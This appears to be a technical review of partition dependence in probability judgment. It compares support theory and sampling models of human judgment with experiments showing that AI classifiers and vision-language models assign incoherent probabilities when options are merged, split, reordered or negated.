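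Support theory can explain partition dependence because naming the parts of the alternatives raises their support, which is in the denominator, and so lowers the judged probability of the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sunday has a support of 3, Saturday 2 and the five weekdays 5 in total when each is named, and that a group of days keeps 80 percent of its support when a single phrase covers them all. Sunday's judged probability is then 3/(3 + 5.6) = 0.35 against "some other day", 3/(3 + 2 + 4) = 0.33 against "Saturday" and "a weekday", and 3/10 = 0.30 in the full list.

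The probability falls as the list gets longer, as it does under the pull toward equal shares, but here it never drops below 0.30. Support theory alone does not predict a pull toward 1/n. This counts against it as a complete explanation, because people who had watched a series of coloured shapes gave answers between the observed frequency and the equal share, even when the equal share was lower than the observed frequency. The theory alone also does not explain why the two wordings of the Sunday question get different answers. Neither wording names the other six days, so the explanation needs the further assumption that the many-outcome wording makes people think of those days separately.

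Support theory is more successful with questions about one outcome at a time. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, point out that a person judging a single outcome treats all the others as one "residual", which reduces their perceived support. Take three outcomes with supports of 5, 3 and 2, and again let a combined group keep 80 percent of its support. The three answers are 5/9, 3/8.6 and 2/8.4, which sum to 1.14. With two outcomes nothing is combined, so by the formula the answers sum to exactly one. *Support Theory* reports this pattern in people, and also reports stronger subadditivity for probabilities than for frequencies. If that difference applies to the fault-tree experiments, which asked for numbers of cases out of 100, they may understate how much combining branches affects a probability.

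### Evidence against support theory

Naming parts of a category can also lower its estimated probability, which contradicts the theory. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied whether the named examples were typical of their category. Typical examples had no effect, and atypical ones lowered the estimate. For instance, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

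Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret both the general description and the itemized one narrowly. "A disease" brings typical diseases to mind, and a list of unusual ones may replace them instead of adding to them. The judged probability then falls if the unusual diseases have weaker support than the typical ones, and rises if they have stronger support. Listing typical diseases makes little difference because people would have thought of them anyway.

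In four experiments with 1,115 people in total, Hadjichristidis and colleagues found that people overall gave higher probabilities when a description listed varied examples than when it listed similar ones. One question was whether an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", and the varied version named Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki instead. The researchers had matched the cities for typicality and support. In the first experiment, a small pilot, the average for descriptions without examples fell between the other two, so naming examples could raise or lower the average depending on which ones were named.

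Some of the effect may come from a reasonable reading of the question. A person who sees three Eastern European cities may think the question is about Eastern Europe, and a lower answer would then be correct. Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent this reading by adding "as opposed to not travelling to any European city" to the question. They also ran an experiment with a lottery, which left little room for misreading.

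Other findings challenge the probability formula itself. *The Relation Between Probability and Evidence Judgment* reports experiments in which the judgments for two complementary outcomes summed to more than one in some cases and less than one in others. It revises the formula to allow for people treating the event they are judging differently from its alternative. The formula also assumes that a hypothesis has the same support whichever alternative it is compared with. In *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, people judged a cyclist's chances of winning a simulated race, and their answers systematically violated this assumption.

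Support theory is therefore right that judgments depend on descriptions, but its rule that naming an event's parts never lowers its judged probability is false. The rule is still a good approximation when people judge the parts separately and the judgments are added up, because the evidence for subadditivity is much stronger there.

### Judging from a small sample

*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that people estimate a probability by remembering or imagining a small number of cases. Suppose someone at a fair wonders how likely a throw is to hit a coconut, and can recall only one throw, a hit. The relative frequency of hits is 1, but it would be rash to conclude that every throw will hit. Relative frequencies are reliable only in very large samples. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes more than 25,000 cases to be nearly certain that the error is below 0.02.

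In the Bayesian sampler, people correct for this by treating the sample as evidence about an unknown probability and combining it with a general expectation about probabilities. The effect is the same as adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it does not. After N real cases, k of them hits, the estimate is (k + β)/(N + 2β). With β = 1, the single hit gives 2/3 instead of 1. If p is the probability underlying the sample, the average estimate is

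(1 − 2d)p + d, where d = β/(N + 2β)

This is the linear pull with n fixed at two and w = 2d, so the estimate moves toward 1/2 whatever the partition. With ten cases and β = 1, d is 1/12, and the estimate for Sunday is 0.33 whether the judge is considering two, three or seven outcomes. The sampler therefore can't explain why the wording of the Sunday question matters, or why the two-outcome wording lowered estimates on the weekday question.

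It does explain why separate judgments add up to more than 1. Each judgment includes the same d, so the answers for n outcomes sum to 1 + (n − 2)d on average, which is 1.08 for three outcomes and 1.42 for seven when d is 1/12. In the same way, Zhu and Griffiths show that the judgments of two parts of an event sum to d more than the judgment of the whole. The excess is largest when the judge draws no cases and answers 1/2 to every question.

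Noise in memory would produce the same averages. In an earlier model by Costello and Watts, people mistake a hit for a miss, or a miss for a hit, with probability d. A fraction (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) of the cases then look like hits, which simplifies to the formula above. We therefore can't tell from average answers to simple questions whether people are hedging sensibly or just misremembering.

The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, and Zhu and colleagues tested them by asking students about the weather on a random day. In one experiment, 84 students answered every question three times, and the sampler fitted the average answers of 52 of them better than the noise model did. The sampler also fitted the spread of individual answers better if people draw few cases, but the noise model fitted it at least as well if they draw many.

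The correction that makes the sampler more accurate with small samples also makes it incoherent, but this incoherence is avoidable in principle. A judge could assign imaginary cases to each of the smallest outcomes, so that "A or B" received the cases assigned to A and those assigned to B. Zhu and colleagues note that such judgments would be coherent on average, and that people's judgments are not. They suggest that using the same correction for every question may be easier, since it is often unclear whether an event counts as one outcome or several.

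Zhu and colleagues also separate two effects that are both called unpacking. When people judge the parts one by one, the total almost always exceeds their judgment of the whole, as the formula predicts. When they make a single judgment about an event whose parts are listed in the question, the answer can go up or down. The simple sampler predicts no change in the second case. In a more realistic version, the search for cases starts with the listed examples and moves on to similar ones. This version predicts that the answer will rise if the examples are common and fall if they are rare, which fits the results on atypical diseases.

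### Merging two options

Suppose that a list of n options, with n at least three, includes A and B, and that someone replaces them with a single option, "A or B". Under the linear pull, the two original options together receive

(1 − w)(s(A) + s(B)) + 2w/n

where s(A) and s(B) are the probabilities that the evidence supports. The merged option is one of n − 1, so it receives

(1 − w)(s(A) + s(B)) + w/(n − 1)

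The evidence terms are the same. Merging therefore lowers the combined probability by 2w/n − w/(n − 1), which simplifies to

w(n − 2) / (n(n − 1))

Merging two options lowers their total probability by w/6 if the original list has three or four options, and by less if it is longer. If the evidence supports 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and w is 0.3, the judge gives A 0.45 and B 0.31, a total of 0.76, but gives "A or B" only 0.71. Since w can't exceed 1, the linear pull can't explain a loss greater than 1/6 from a single merger. The larger gaps in the laboratory markets don't contradict this limit, because both groups there traded three claims, so the gaps didn't come from a single merger.

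The loss arises because the merged option receives one equal share, whereas its two members received one each. A judge who remembered that "A or B" stands for two of the original n options would give it 2/n, and there would be no loss. The people who gave the weekdays 5/7 reasoned this way. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether the judge counts the listed options or the outcomes they stand for.

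A stronger pull makes the loss larger but can never push "A or B" below A. Let s(AB) be the evidence-based probability of the merged option. Under the linear pull, the merged option exceeds A by

(1 − w)(s(AB) − s(A)) + w/(n(n − 1))

If adding B to the description does not reduce the description's support, the first term is zero or more. The second is positive whenever there is any pull toward the equal share, because an equal share of a shorter list is larger. The odds form gives the same result, because the odds from the equal share rise from 1/(n − 1) to 1/(n − 2) and the odds from the evidence do not fall, so their product rises. In the version where each option's probability is proportional to s¹⁻ʷ, merging also removes B as a competitor, which can only raise the merged option's probability.

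A judge who ranks "A or B" below A must therefore be doing something else. With three options and w = 0.3, adding B would have to lower the evidence-based probability by more than 0.07 to reverse the ranking. The work on atypical examples suggests this could happen if an unlikely B draws attention away from A. Averaging could also cause it. Some psychologists think that people judge "A and B" by averaging their judgments of A and B. A judge who did this for "A or B" would rank it below the more likely option whenever the two judgments differed enough.

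The sampler offers a third explanation, limited to certain cases, for why people might rate "A or B" as less likely than A. Zhu and colleagues allow that people may draw fewer cases for "A or B", since each case takes two checks, and fewer cases mean a stronger pull toward 1/2. Suppose A has a probability of 0.80 and "A or B" has a probability of 0.85. With β = 1, ten cases for A give an average estimate of 0.75, while four cases for "A or B" give 0.73. The averages can reverse this way only when A is more likely than not, because the stronger pull raises the estimate for "A or B" when its probability is below 1/2. Individual answers can also reverse by chance, since the judge draws new cases for each question.

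The predictions in the table use the linear form of the pull and assume that a separate yes/no question brings only two outcomes to mind. The sampling column gives averages for yes/no questions, with the same number of cases for each question unless otherwise noted.

| Comparison | Pull toward equal shares | Support theory | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" and "not A", asked separately | Sum to 1 | Sum to 1 | Sum to 1 |
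| Three outcomes, asked about separately | Sum to 1 + w/2 (or to 1 if the judge thinks of all three each time) | Sum to 1 or more | Sum to 1 + d |
| "A or B" against A and B | Below their sum by w/6 in a list of three or four; never below either one | At or below their sum; never below either one | Below their sum by d; below A only if A is more likely than not and "A or B" gets fewer cases |
| An event with its parts named, against the same event without them | No change, or a rise if the judge counts each part as an outcome | No change or a rise | No change, or a shift either way if the search starts from the named parts |

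## When listed options are merged or split

Some models often rate "A or B" as less probable than A, which neither a pull toward equal shares nor support theory allows. The clearest evidence comes from *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, in which Noh, Hong and Kang tested decision models that answer multiple-choice questions about images.

### Merged options in questions about images

The models are from the open d3 family, which has five sizes, from 0.85 billion to 26 billion parameters. A d3 model takes an image, a question and a list of options, computes a score for each option, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Noh and colleagues took 1,050 questions from seven benchmarks. Of these, 141 had three options, 705 had four, and the rest had five or six. Each question had exactly one correct option, so its options formed a partition.

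The researchers asked each question in three random orders and averaged the answers to get a reference distribution. They then regrouped the options in three ways. Two versions joined a pair of options into one, such as "2 or 1" in a question about the number of curtains in a picture, and the third divided the whole list into fewer groups. The researchers chose all the groupings at random, without regard to which answer was correct. This produced 3,427 merged options. By additivity, the probability of each should equal the sum of its members' probabilities in the reference distribution.

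One question asked where a guitar was relative to a dog. The smallest model gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When "upper left" and "bottom right" were merged into one option, it gave that option only 0.31 and chose "center", the only other option.

To measure such errors over a whole list, Noh and colleagues define the partition violation:

V = ½ × Σ |p(B) − P(B)|

The sum is over all groups B in the regrouped question, where p(B) is the probability the model gives B and P(B) is the total probability B's members had in the reference. The result is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no group has a nonzero probability in both.

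A question about the number of beds in a picture shows the calculation. In the reference, the smallest model gave "1" a probability of 0.95, "2" 0.04, and "0" and "3" almost nothing. In the regrouped question, it gave "1 or 3" 0.22, "2" 0.74 and "0" 0.04. The probabilities differ by 0.73, 0.70 and 0.04, and half the sum of these differences is about 0.73. The researchers picked this extreme case by a rule that favours large errors.

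On average, the smallest model gave a merged option a probability 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of its members' probabilities. In 31 percent of cases, the merged option fell at least 5 points below its most likely member, which is impossible if the probabilities are coherent. The table shows the average error in percentage points for each model size, separately for merged options that did and did not contain the correct answer.

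| Parameters | All merged options | With the correct answer | Without it | Partition violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | −11.5 | −14.4 | −8.5 | 14.8 |
| 2.2 billion | −9.0 | −12.0 | −6.0 | 14.3 |
| 4.5 billion | −9.3 | −11.9 | −6.8 | 16.4 |
| 8.4 billion | −8.7 | −11.1 | −6.4 | 15.0 |
| 26 billion | −5.4 | −6.7 | −4.0 | 10.2 |

When options are merged, the largest model loses less than half as much probability as the smallest, but the partition violation does not fall steadily with size. Merged options that contain the correct answer lose more percentage points, partly because their members' total is higher to begin with. Merged options without the correct answer still lose a large share of their members' total. In the smallest model, they receive about two thirds of it.

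Merged options lost 11.0 points on average on questions that the smallest model answered correctly and 12.2 on those it got wrong, so poor knowledge of the answer does not explain the loss. The partition violation stayed between 14.1 and 15.1 points when the researchers wrote "one of", "either" or "any of", so the word "or" does not explain it. The violation was still 12.6 points when they replaced the picture with a blank one. The error therefore seems to come mostly from how the model handles the list of options rather than from the picture.

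Partition violations were smaller when the models were more confident. When the smallest model gave its top option at least 0.9 in the reference, the violation averaged 9.3 points, compared with 16 to 17 points on other questions. For the largest model, it ranged from 3.1 points on the questions where the model was most confident to 18.8 where it was least confident. This resembles the finding that people rely less on equal shares when they know more, although a model's confidence is only a rough measure of its knowledge.

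These errors can change what software does with a model's answer. Suppose a program acts whenever an event's probability exceeds 0.5. For 18.6 percent of merged options, the smallest model's answer to the regrouped question would lead to a different decision than its original answers would.

### Why a pull toward equal shares does not fit

A calculation from Noh and colleagues' figures rules out a pull toward equal shares as the main cause, though they do not test for one. When two options in a list of three or four merge, the linear pull lowers their combined probability by w/6, where w is the weight on the equal share. A loss of 11.5 points would therefore require a w of about 0.7. The w needed is actually somewhat higher, because the pull predicts smaller average losses for longer lists and for the random divisions.

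With a weight of 0.7, however, a judge certain of one answer out of three would give it a probability of only 0.3 + 0.7/3 = 0.53, and less in a longer list. The smallest model gave its top option at least 0.9 on 240 of the 1,050 questions. In the guitar example, an answer of 0.98 in a list of three is possible only if w is about 0.03 or less. With a weight that small, the probability could fall by at most half a percentage point, but it fell by at least 67 points.

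The explanation still fails if the weight varies from question to question, because even the strongest pull cannot by itself give a merged option a lower probability than its most likely member.

Noh and colleagues define an option's strength as its probability divided by the total probability of the options outside the merger. Coherence requires a merged option's strength to equal the sum of its members' strengths. They compared this rule with three others: the larger of the two strengths, their arithmetic mean, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product). The sum gave the worst predictions at all four model sizes for which they report the comparison. The geometric mean was best for the three smaller models, and the arithmetic mean was best for the 8.4-billion-parameter model.

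Averaging the strengths of two options can make "A or B" appear less likely than A alone. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08. If C has a strength of 1, A and B have strengths of 11.25 and 0.25. Adding these gives "A or B" the coherent probability of 0.92, but their arithmetic mean gives 0.85 and their geometric mean 0.63, both below A's 0.90.

In a model that converts scores into probabilities, the geometric mean corresponds to giving the merged option a score halfway between its members' scores, if the other scores stay the same. The model then behaves as if "upper left or bottom right" were one half-right answer instead of two chances of being right. Averaging is only a rough description, since even the best rule was typically off by a factor of about 1.7 in the smallest model and 2.5 in the 8.4-billion-parameter one, compared with 3.1 and 3.5 for the sum.

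### Generative vision models

Noh and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-Instruct, a family of vision models that generate text. They labelled the options with letters in the prompt and read the first-token probabilities of those letters. At three sizes from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the partition violation was 21.7 to 23.8 points, higher than in any of the d3 models. Between 22.9 and 31.2 percent of merged options received a probability at least 5 points below that of their most likely member.

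Much of the measured violation comes from the order of the options. Each regrouped question presented its options in a new random order, while the reference averaged three orders, so a model that was coherent but sensitive to order would still show a violation. The researchers estimated the size of this order effect by measuring how far an answer to a single order typically lies from the three-order average. It came to 3.3 of the 14.8 points for the smallest d3 model, but to about 15 of 22 points for the smallest Qwen model and 14 of 24 for the largest.

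The average error of merged options is a safer measure of the effect of grouping, because random orders should raise about as many merged options as they lower. This error was −7.4 and −5.8 points for the two larger Qwen models but only −1.0 for the smallest, so order may explain many of the cases where the smallest model's merged options fell below a member.

The results here also depend on how the probability is measured. In another test, the smallest Qwen model had to copy out the text of its chosen option. On the original questions, 93 percent of its probability went to the listed texts. After two options were merged, only 64 percent did, and in the samples the researchers inspected, the model often wrote just one of the two, such as "8" for "5 or 8". A merged option can therefore lose probability because the model rarely produces answers of that form.

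### Categories and the labels inside them

Every merged option in these tests lists its members. Noh and colleagues did not test options that name a broader event, such as "left half". Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested such options in text, using Jev and Laya, a small decision model with public weights.

Joy used 2,500 examples from three data sets whose labels are grouped into categories. TREC sorts factual questions by the kind of answer they need, with 50 labels in 6 categories. CLINC150 and MASSIVE sort requests by what the user wants. CLINC150 has 150 labels in 10 categories, and the English part of MASSIVE has 60 labels in 18. For each example, Joy asked the model to choose a category, to choose among all the labels, and to choose among the labels in each category, assuming that category was right.

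A category's probability should equal the sum of its labels' probabilities. The table gives the average total variation distance between the category probabilities and these sums. It also compares the accuracy of choosing directly among the labels with that of a staged decision. The staged decision multiplies each category's probability by the probability of each label within it, then picks the label with the highest product.

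| Data set | Model | Distance between categories and summed labels | Direct accuracy | Staged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 72.2% | 60.4% |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 91.0% | 68.1% |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 23.8% | 33.0% |

Both models are clearly incoherent, but staging the decision made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate on every data set. The distance therefore doesn't show which set of answers is better. For example, on a TREC question about how far the service line is from the net in tennis, Laya correctly gave "numeric" 0.97 when it chose among the six categories. When it chose among all 50 labels, it gave the numeric labels a total of 0.003 and picked "sport". Even where staging improves accuracy, it can make confidence less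 reliable. On MASSIVE, the average gap between Laya's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.046 to 0.124.

Jev often did worse on the category question. In one CLINC150 example, a user asks for help paying an electricity bill. In the direct question, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. CLINC150 places that label under "banking", but in the category question Jev favoured "utility" and gave "banking" 0.00. The staged decision therefore gave "pay bill" no probability and chose "calculator".

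"Utility" is a reasonable category for an electricity bill if the word means a company that supplies power. Joy's wording gave Jev only the names of the categories, so Jev may have judged a different event from the one the data set defines. Such a change of meaning is not partition dependence. The accuracy figures suggest that these misunderstandings could be common. Jev was right 68.3 percent of the time when asked for a CLINC150 category, but 91.0 percent of the time when asked for a label, which determines the category. Joy's distances combine these misunderstandings with any effect of grouping, and the experiment can't separate the two.

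The number of options also affects Laya's temperature, a preset number by which it divides its scores before converting them into probabilities. A lower temperature makes the answer more confident. The temperature is 1.0 for lists of six to ten options and 0.5 for longer lists, so in TREC and CLINC150 Laya answered the category question and the direct label question at different temperatures. This can't fully explain the distances between its answers, because the largest was on MASSIVE, where both lists have more than ten options and therefore the same temperature.

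Label order could explain more of the disagreement. In a check on 30 examples from each data set, shuffling the labels moved Laya's direct answers by an average distance of 0.45 to 0.55, close to the distances in the table. Jev's answers moved by only 0.06 to 0.17, so order accounts for much less of its disagreement.

Joy's figures also can't show whether categories lose probability on average. Every category in the list is a group of labels, and both sets of totals sum to one, so any probability one category loses must go to others. The vision tests could reveal an average loss because most of the regrouped lists had a merged option alongside unmerged ones.

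### Listing the same answer twice

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested what happens when an option is split without changing its meaning. They gave Jev two labels for each text, the correct one and the strongest wrong one, and then added a paraphrase of the wrong label. They report the results for 547 texts on which both original labels had received at least 0.05.

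The correct label's average probability fell only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.640. The wrong label and its paraphrase together received 0.360, about a third of which went to the paraphrase. If Jev had scored each option independently and then rescaled the scores, the correct label would have dropped to about 0.49. Kev-4B, which does work this way, showed a drop close to that prediction.

Under the linear pull, replacing two options with three lowers the correct label's probability by w/6, so Jev's drop of 1.6 points corresponds to a w of only about 0.1. Splitting the wrong answer raised its total slightly, as we would expect from the merging results. The comparison is loose because a label and its paraphrase describe the same event, so the three options don't form a partition. A judge who notices the duplication can also easily correct for it.

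### Longer lists

Unlike regrouping, adding a new option introduces another possibility, so the probability of A can fall without incoherence. But if exactly one option is correct and the new one is wrong, the odds between A and B should stay the same, since the new option reduces both probabilities by the same proportion. Economists and psychologists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

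*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about how important family is in life. With all the answers listed, a language model might assign 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". With the rarely chosen "not at all important" removed, it might assign them 75 and 15 percent, which lowers the odds between them from 12:1 to 5:1. Someone who would have picked the missing answer must now choose another, which could raise "not very important" but doesn't explain why "very important" would fall.

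Jev also breaks the rule. In the experiments by Rajput and colleagues, adding even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability shifted the odds between the correct label and its rival by more than they varied between repeated requests. The shifts grew with the length of the list. When the added options were unrelated, a typical shift would turn a 70 percent chance of one label over the other into about 64 or 75 percent in a list of four options, and into about 46 or 86 percent in a list of 255. The two original labels always came first, so their positions cannot explain why the shifts grew.

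In long lists, the unrelated options moved the odds against the correct label on average, and accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent. Laya shows the opposite tendency. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) compared lists where each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the correct option over a fixed rival by 1.3 to 7.9, depending on the model version and the set of questions. Under the linear pull, the odds would also move toward the better-supported option, because the equal share shrinks as the list grows. The linear pull cannot explain Jev's move in the other direction.

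Generative language models become much less accurate when choosing from very long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested lists of 5 to 640 candidates with one correct answer. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 98.5 percent of the time from 5 candidates, 77.5 percent from 160 and 49.0 percent from 640. In a separate check on the three smaller models, longer prompts alone did not have this effect. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of filler lowered their accuracy by at most 8.5 points.

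Lin and colleagues also found that as the list grew, the probability of the correct answer fell and that of the strongest wrong answer rose. In one model, going from 5 to 160 candidates lowered the first probability from 0.88 to 0.44 and raised the second from 0.11 to 0.22. This is weaker evidence of incoherence than the tests on Jev and Laya, which kept the rival answer fixed. The strongest of 159 wrong answers will usually be more plausible than the strongest of four, so even a coherent judge would give the correct answer lower odds against it.

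### Order without regrouping

Shuffling a list leaves the partition unchanged, so a change in the answer is an error but not partition dependence. Order effects are easy to confuse with partition dependence because merging options also changes the positions of the remaining ones, and the effect of order grows with the length of the list.

Models favour early positions in long lists. Lin and colleagues spread the correct diagnoses evenly through lists of 160 candidates, yet 81 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers came from the first fifth of the list, as did 69 percent of Phi-4-mini's and 46 percent of Qwen3-30B's. To test whether a preference for small index numbers caused this, the researchers reversed the numbering. The answers still came mostly from the front of the list. Llama-3.1-8B also had more trouble finding correct answers when the researchers placed them later among the same wrong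 ones.

The order of options also affects answers when lists are short. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, asked Qwen3-8B to classify banking requests and then shuffled the options. Shuffling changed 4.7 percent of its answers when there were two options and 17.0 percent when there were twenty. Across five sets of questions, one shuffle changed an average of 5.3 percent of Jev's answers, 13.2 percent of GPT-6 Luna's and 30.6 percent of Laya's.

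Huang and colleagues also measured Qwen3-8B's certainty by having it judge each option alone, so that order could not affect the result. In lists of twenty, shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the top option scored below 0.8 on this measure, but only 7 percent when it scored at least 0.999. The probabilities from the full list were a poor guide to which answers would change, since the top option averaged at least 0.93 in both cases. The smallest d3 model's partition violation was also larger when it was less confident, so an experiment on grouping most needs to average over several orders when the model is uncertain.

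## Asking about outcomes one at a time or in one list

Researchers can ask a model for the probabilities of the same three outcomes in one list or in three separate yes/no questions. Separate answers, unlike those in a list, need not sum to one, so their sum can reveal errors that a list hides. Li and colleagues compared the two formats in September 2026, using the decision model Jev and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. On average, Jev's separate answers summed to 1.14 and Qwen's first-token probabilities to 0.71.

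### Ten linked questions

The 160 cases came from two public data sets. In the 100 from ChaosNLI, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the first makes the second definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). In the 60 from PubMedQA, it reads a medical research question with background passages and judges whether the passages support a yes, support a no, or leave the matter uncertain. The researchers renamed these answers "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid asking whether the label is "not no".

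Every question began with a paragraph that defined the three labels and stated that exactly one applies. For each label A, Li and colleagues asked whether the label is A, whether it is not A, and whether it is B or C (the other two). Their tenth question was which label applies. They sent Jev each question twice, in a separate request each time. They ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off and read its first-token probabilities for all ten questions. For the questions about "A" and "not A", they also had Qwen write out its probabilities.

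The table covers the 480 pairs of questions about a label and its negation, whose probabilities should sum to one.

| | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 1 | 196 | 10 |

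Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation came closest to summing to 1. Qwen's first-token probabilities often favoured "no" for both, averaging 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". Qwen's written probabilities had fewer errors above 0.1 than Jev's, but those errors were so large that Qwen's average error was about twice Jev's.

### Noise and other possible causes

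Jev's answers to identical requests vary slightly, so even a coherent judge with the same variation would give pairs of probabilities whose sums differ slightly from 1. To estimate this difference, Li and colleagues subtracted each pair's sum in the second round of requests from its sum in the first. The subtraction cancels any stable error and leaves the noise of two rounds, so they divided by √2 to get the noise of one. This noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's actual error. Qwen's first-token probabilities also varied slightly between runs, with a noise floor of 0.006 on the 20 cases the researchers repeated.

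The gap between the systems was as large as before on the 253 pairs where they gave label A similar probabilities (within 0.10). On these pairs, Jev missed by 0.028 and Qwen's first-token readout by 0.257. Differences in confidence therefore do not explain the gap, although a system that answers near 0 or 1 has little room to miss. Misread double negatives do not explain it either. Without "contradiction" and "negative", whose negations are double negatives, Jev's error fell slightly to 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385.

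Jev's errors were largest when its probability for A was near 1/2. They averaged 0.142 when that probability was within 0.2 of 1/2, and 0.018 when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token errors were about as large in its most confident answers (0.272) as in its least confident ones (0.296).

The study has no paraphrase control, so it doesn't measure how much answers change under rewordings unrelated to negation or grouping. This matters more for Jev because its errors are small. "Not A" and "either B or C" describe the same event, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its error on negation. Li and colleagues also cite an audit of Jev on topic classification, where the negation errors averaged only 0.016 and were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Some of Jev's incoherence may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording. Random sensitivity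 would not explain why Jev's three separate answers summed to more than one in 159 of the 160 cases, but a bias tied to the phrase "Is it true that the label is" could.

### What changes between the two formats

The probabilities in a list of three labels sum to one, so they average 1/3. When Jev was asked about each label separately, its probabilities averaged 0.380. Jev's answers for the same label differed by 0.091 on average between the two formats, and Qwen's first-token answers differed by 0.131.

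Dividing the separate answers by their total makes them sum to one, but they still differ from the answers given in one list. After this division, the average difference was 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen. The format therefore affects the labels' relative probabilities as well as their total.

The list also seems to give better answers. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev one yes/no question per option and took the option with the highest probability of "yes". This was correct 78.5 percent of the time, even with full credit for every tie, compared with 85.4 percent when the same options were in one list. The separate answers were more stable, because the ratios between them barely changed when the researchers added up to 126 further options, whereas the odds in a list shifted. Comparing the options makes Jev's list answers more accurate, but it also makes each answer depend on which other options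 are present.

Putting several questions into one request made almost no difference to Jev's answers. Rajput and colleagues asked a two-option question together with up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions, and the average probability changed by less than 0.0006. Li and colleagues sent all ten questions about a case at once and found the same negation error as before. Jev apparently does not use its answer to one question when it answers the next.

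TypeSafe, which develops Jev, does not regard every such mismatch as an error. According to Li and colleagues, its documentation describes a yes/no question as absolute and a choice question as relative to its options. This is a good defence when the options do not form a partition. Take an article about a football club's finances and the options "sport" and "business". Both yes/no questions could deserve a probability of 0.9, but the probabilities in a list must sum to 1. For an article about cooking, both could deserve 0.01, and the list would still have to sum to 1. The mismatch is not incoherent in either case, because only the list question assumes that exactly one option is right.

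The defence does not cover Li and colleagues' questions, which all state that exactly one of three labels applies, so "The label is A" is the same event in both formats. It also cannot justify probabilities for a statement and its negation that fail to sum to one, because they should do so whatever the options are. TypeSafe's advice to users not to carry a decision threshold from one format to the other is sensible given these results.

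Both studies describe Jev in its first weeks. Li and colleagues tested version 1.13. TypeSafe's *Jev*, a company announcement, describes an improved version 1.14.0, so the size of the errors may have changed.

### Does a pull toward 1/2 explain the errors?

A yes/no question has two outcomes, so a judge who leans toward equal probabilities would move every answer toward 1/2. That would raise the probability of a single label, which averages 1/3, and lower the combined probability of the other two, which averages 2/3. Li and colleagues do not test this explanation, but their published averages allow a rough test.

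In a partition of three, the coherent probabilities of A, B and C average 1/3 whichever label is correct, and those of their complements average 2/3. Under a linear pull with weight w, the average answer about a single label is

(1 − w)/3 + w/2 = 1/3 + w/6

and the average answer about a complement is 2/3 − w/6. Jev's answers about single labels were 0.047 too high, which gives a w of about 0.28. With that weight, its answers about complements should be 0.047 too low, whether the question says "not A" or "B or C". The table compares the prediction with the observed departures from the coherent averages.

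| Question | Coherent average | Predicted with w = 0.28 | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 0.333 | +0.047 (fitted) | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| Is it not A? | 0.667 | −0.047 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| Is it B or C? | 0.667 | −0.047 | −0.043 | −0.232 | not asked |

The prediction is close for "B or C" and wrong for "not A". Letting w vary between cases would not help if a question and its negation share the same weight, because their probabilities would still sum to exactly one after a pull toward 1/2. Jev's answers about "not A" were 0.029 too low on PubMedQA, where the pull predicts 0.050, but 0.029 too high on ChaosNLI.

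We can try to keep the explanation by adding a constant lean toward "yes" that raises every answer. Fitting w and the lean to the questions about "A" and "B or C" gives a w of 0.27 and almost no lean, while fitting them to "A" and "not A" gives a w of only 0.12 and a lean of 0.027. Since "B or C" and "not A" are the same event, w should be the same in both fits. Jev's w of 0.28 is therefore better read as an upper estimate from one pair of wordings than as a measured property of the model.

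The weight must also vary between questions. If w were always 0.28, every answer would be between 0.14 and 0.86, but some of Jev's answers were 0.01 or 0.99. A smaller weight on easy questions would match the finding that people rely less on equal shares when they know more.

Further evidence suggests that the number of outcomes is not the only factor. Li and colleagues mention an audit in which Jev's yes/no answers differed by 0.125 on average from its answers to choice questions with two options. Both formats have two outcomes, so a pull toward equal shares would not produce this difference. Jev's low answers for "B or C" fit the pull, but they also resemble the losses of merged options in vision models, which the pull could not explain.

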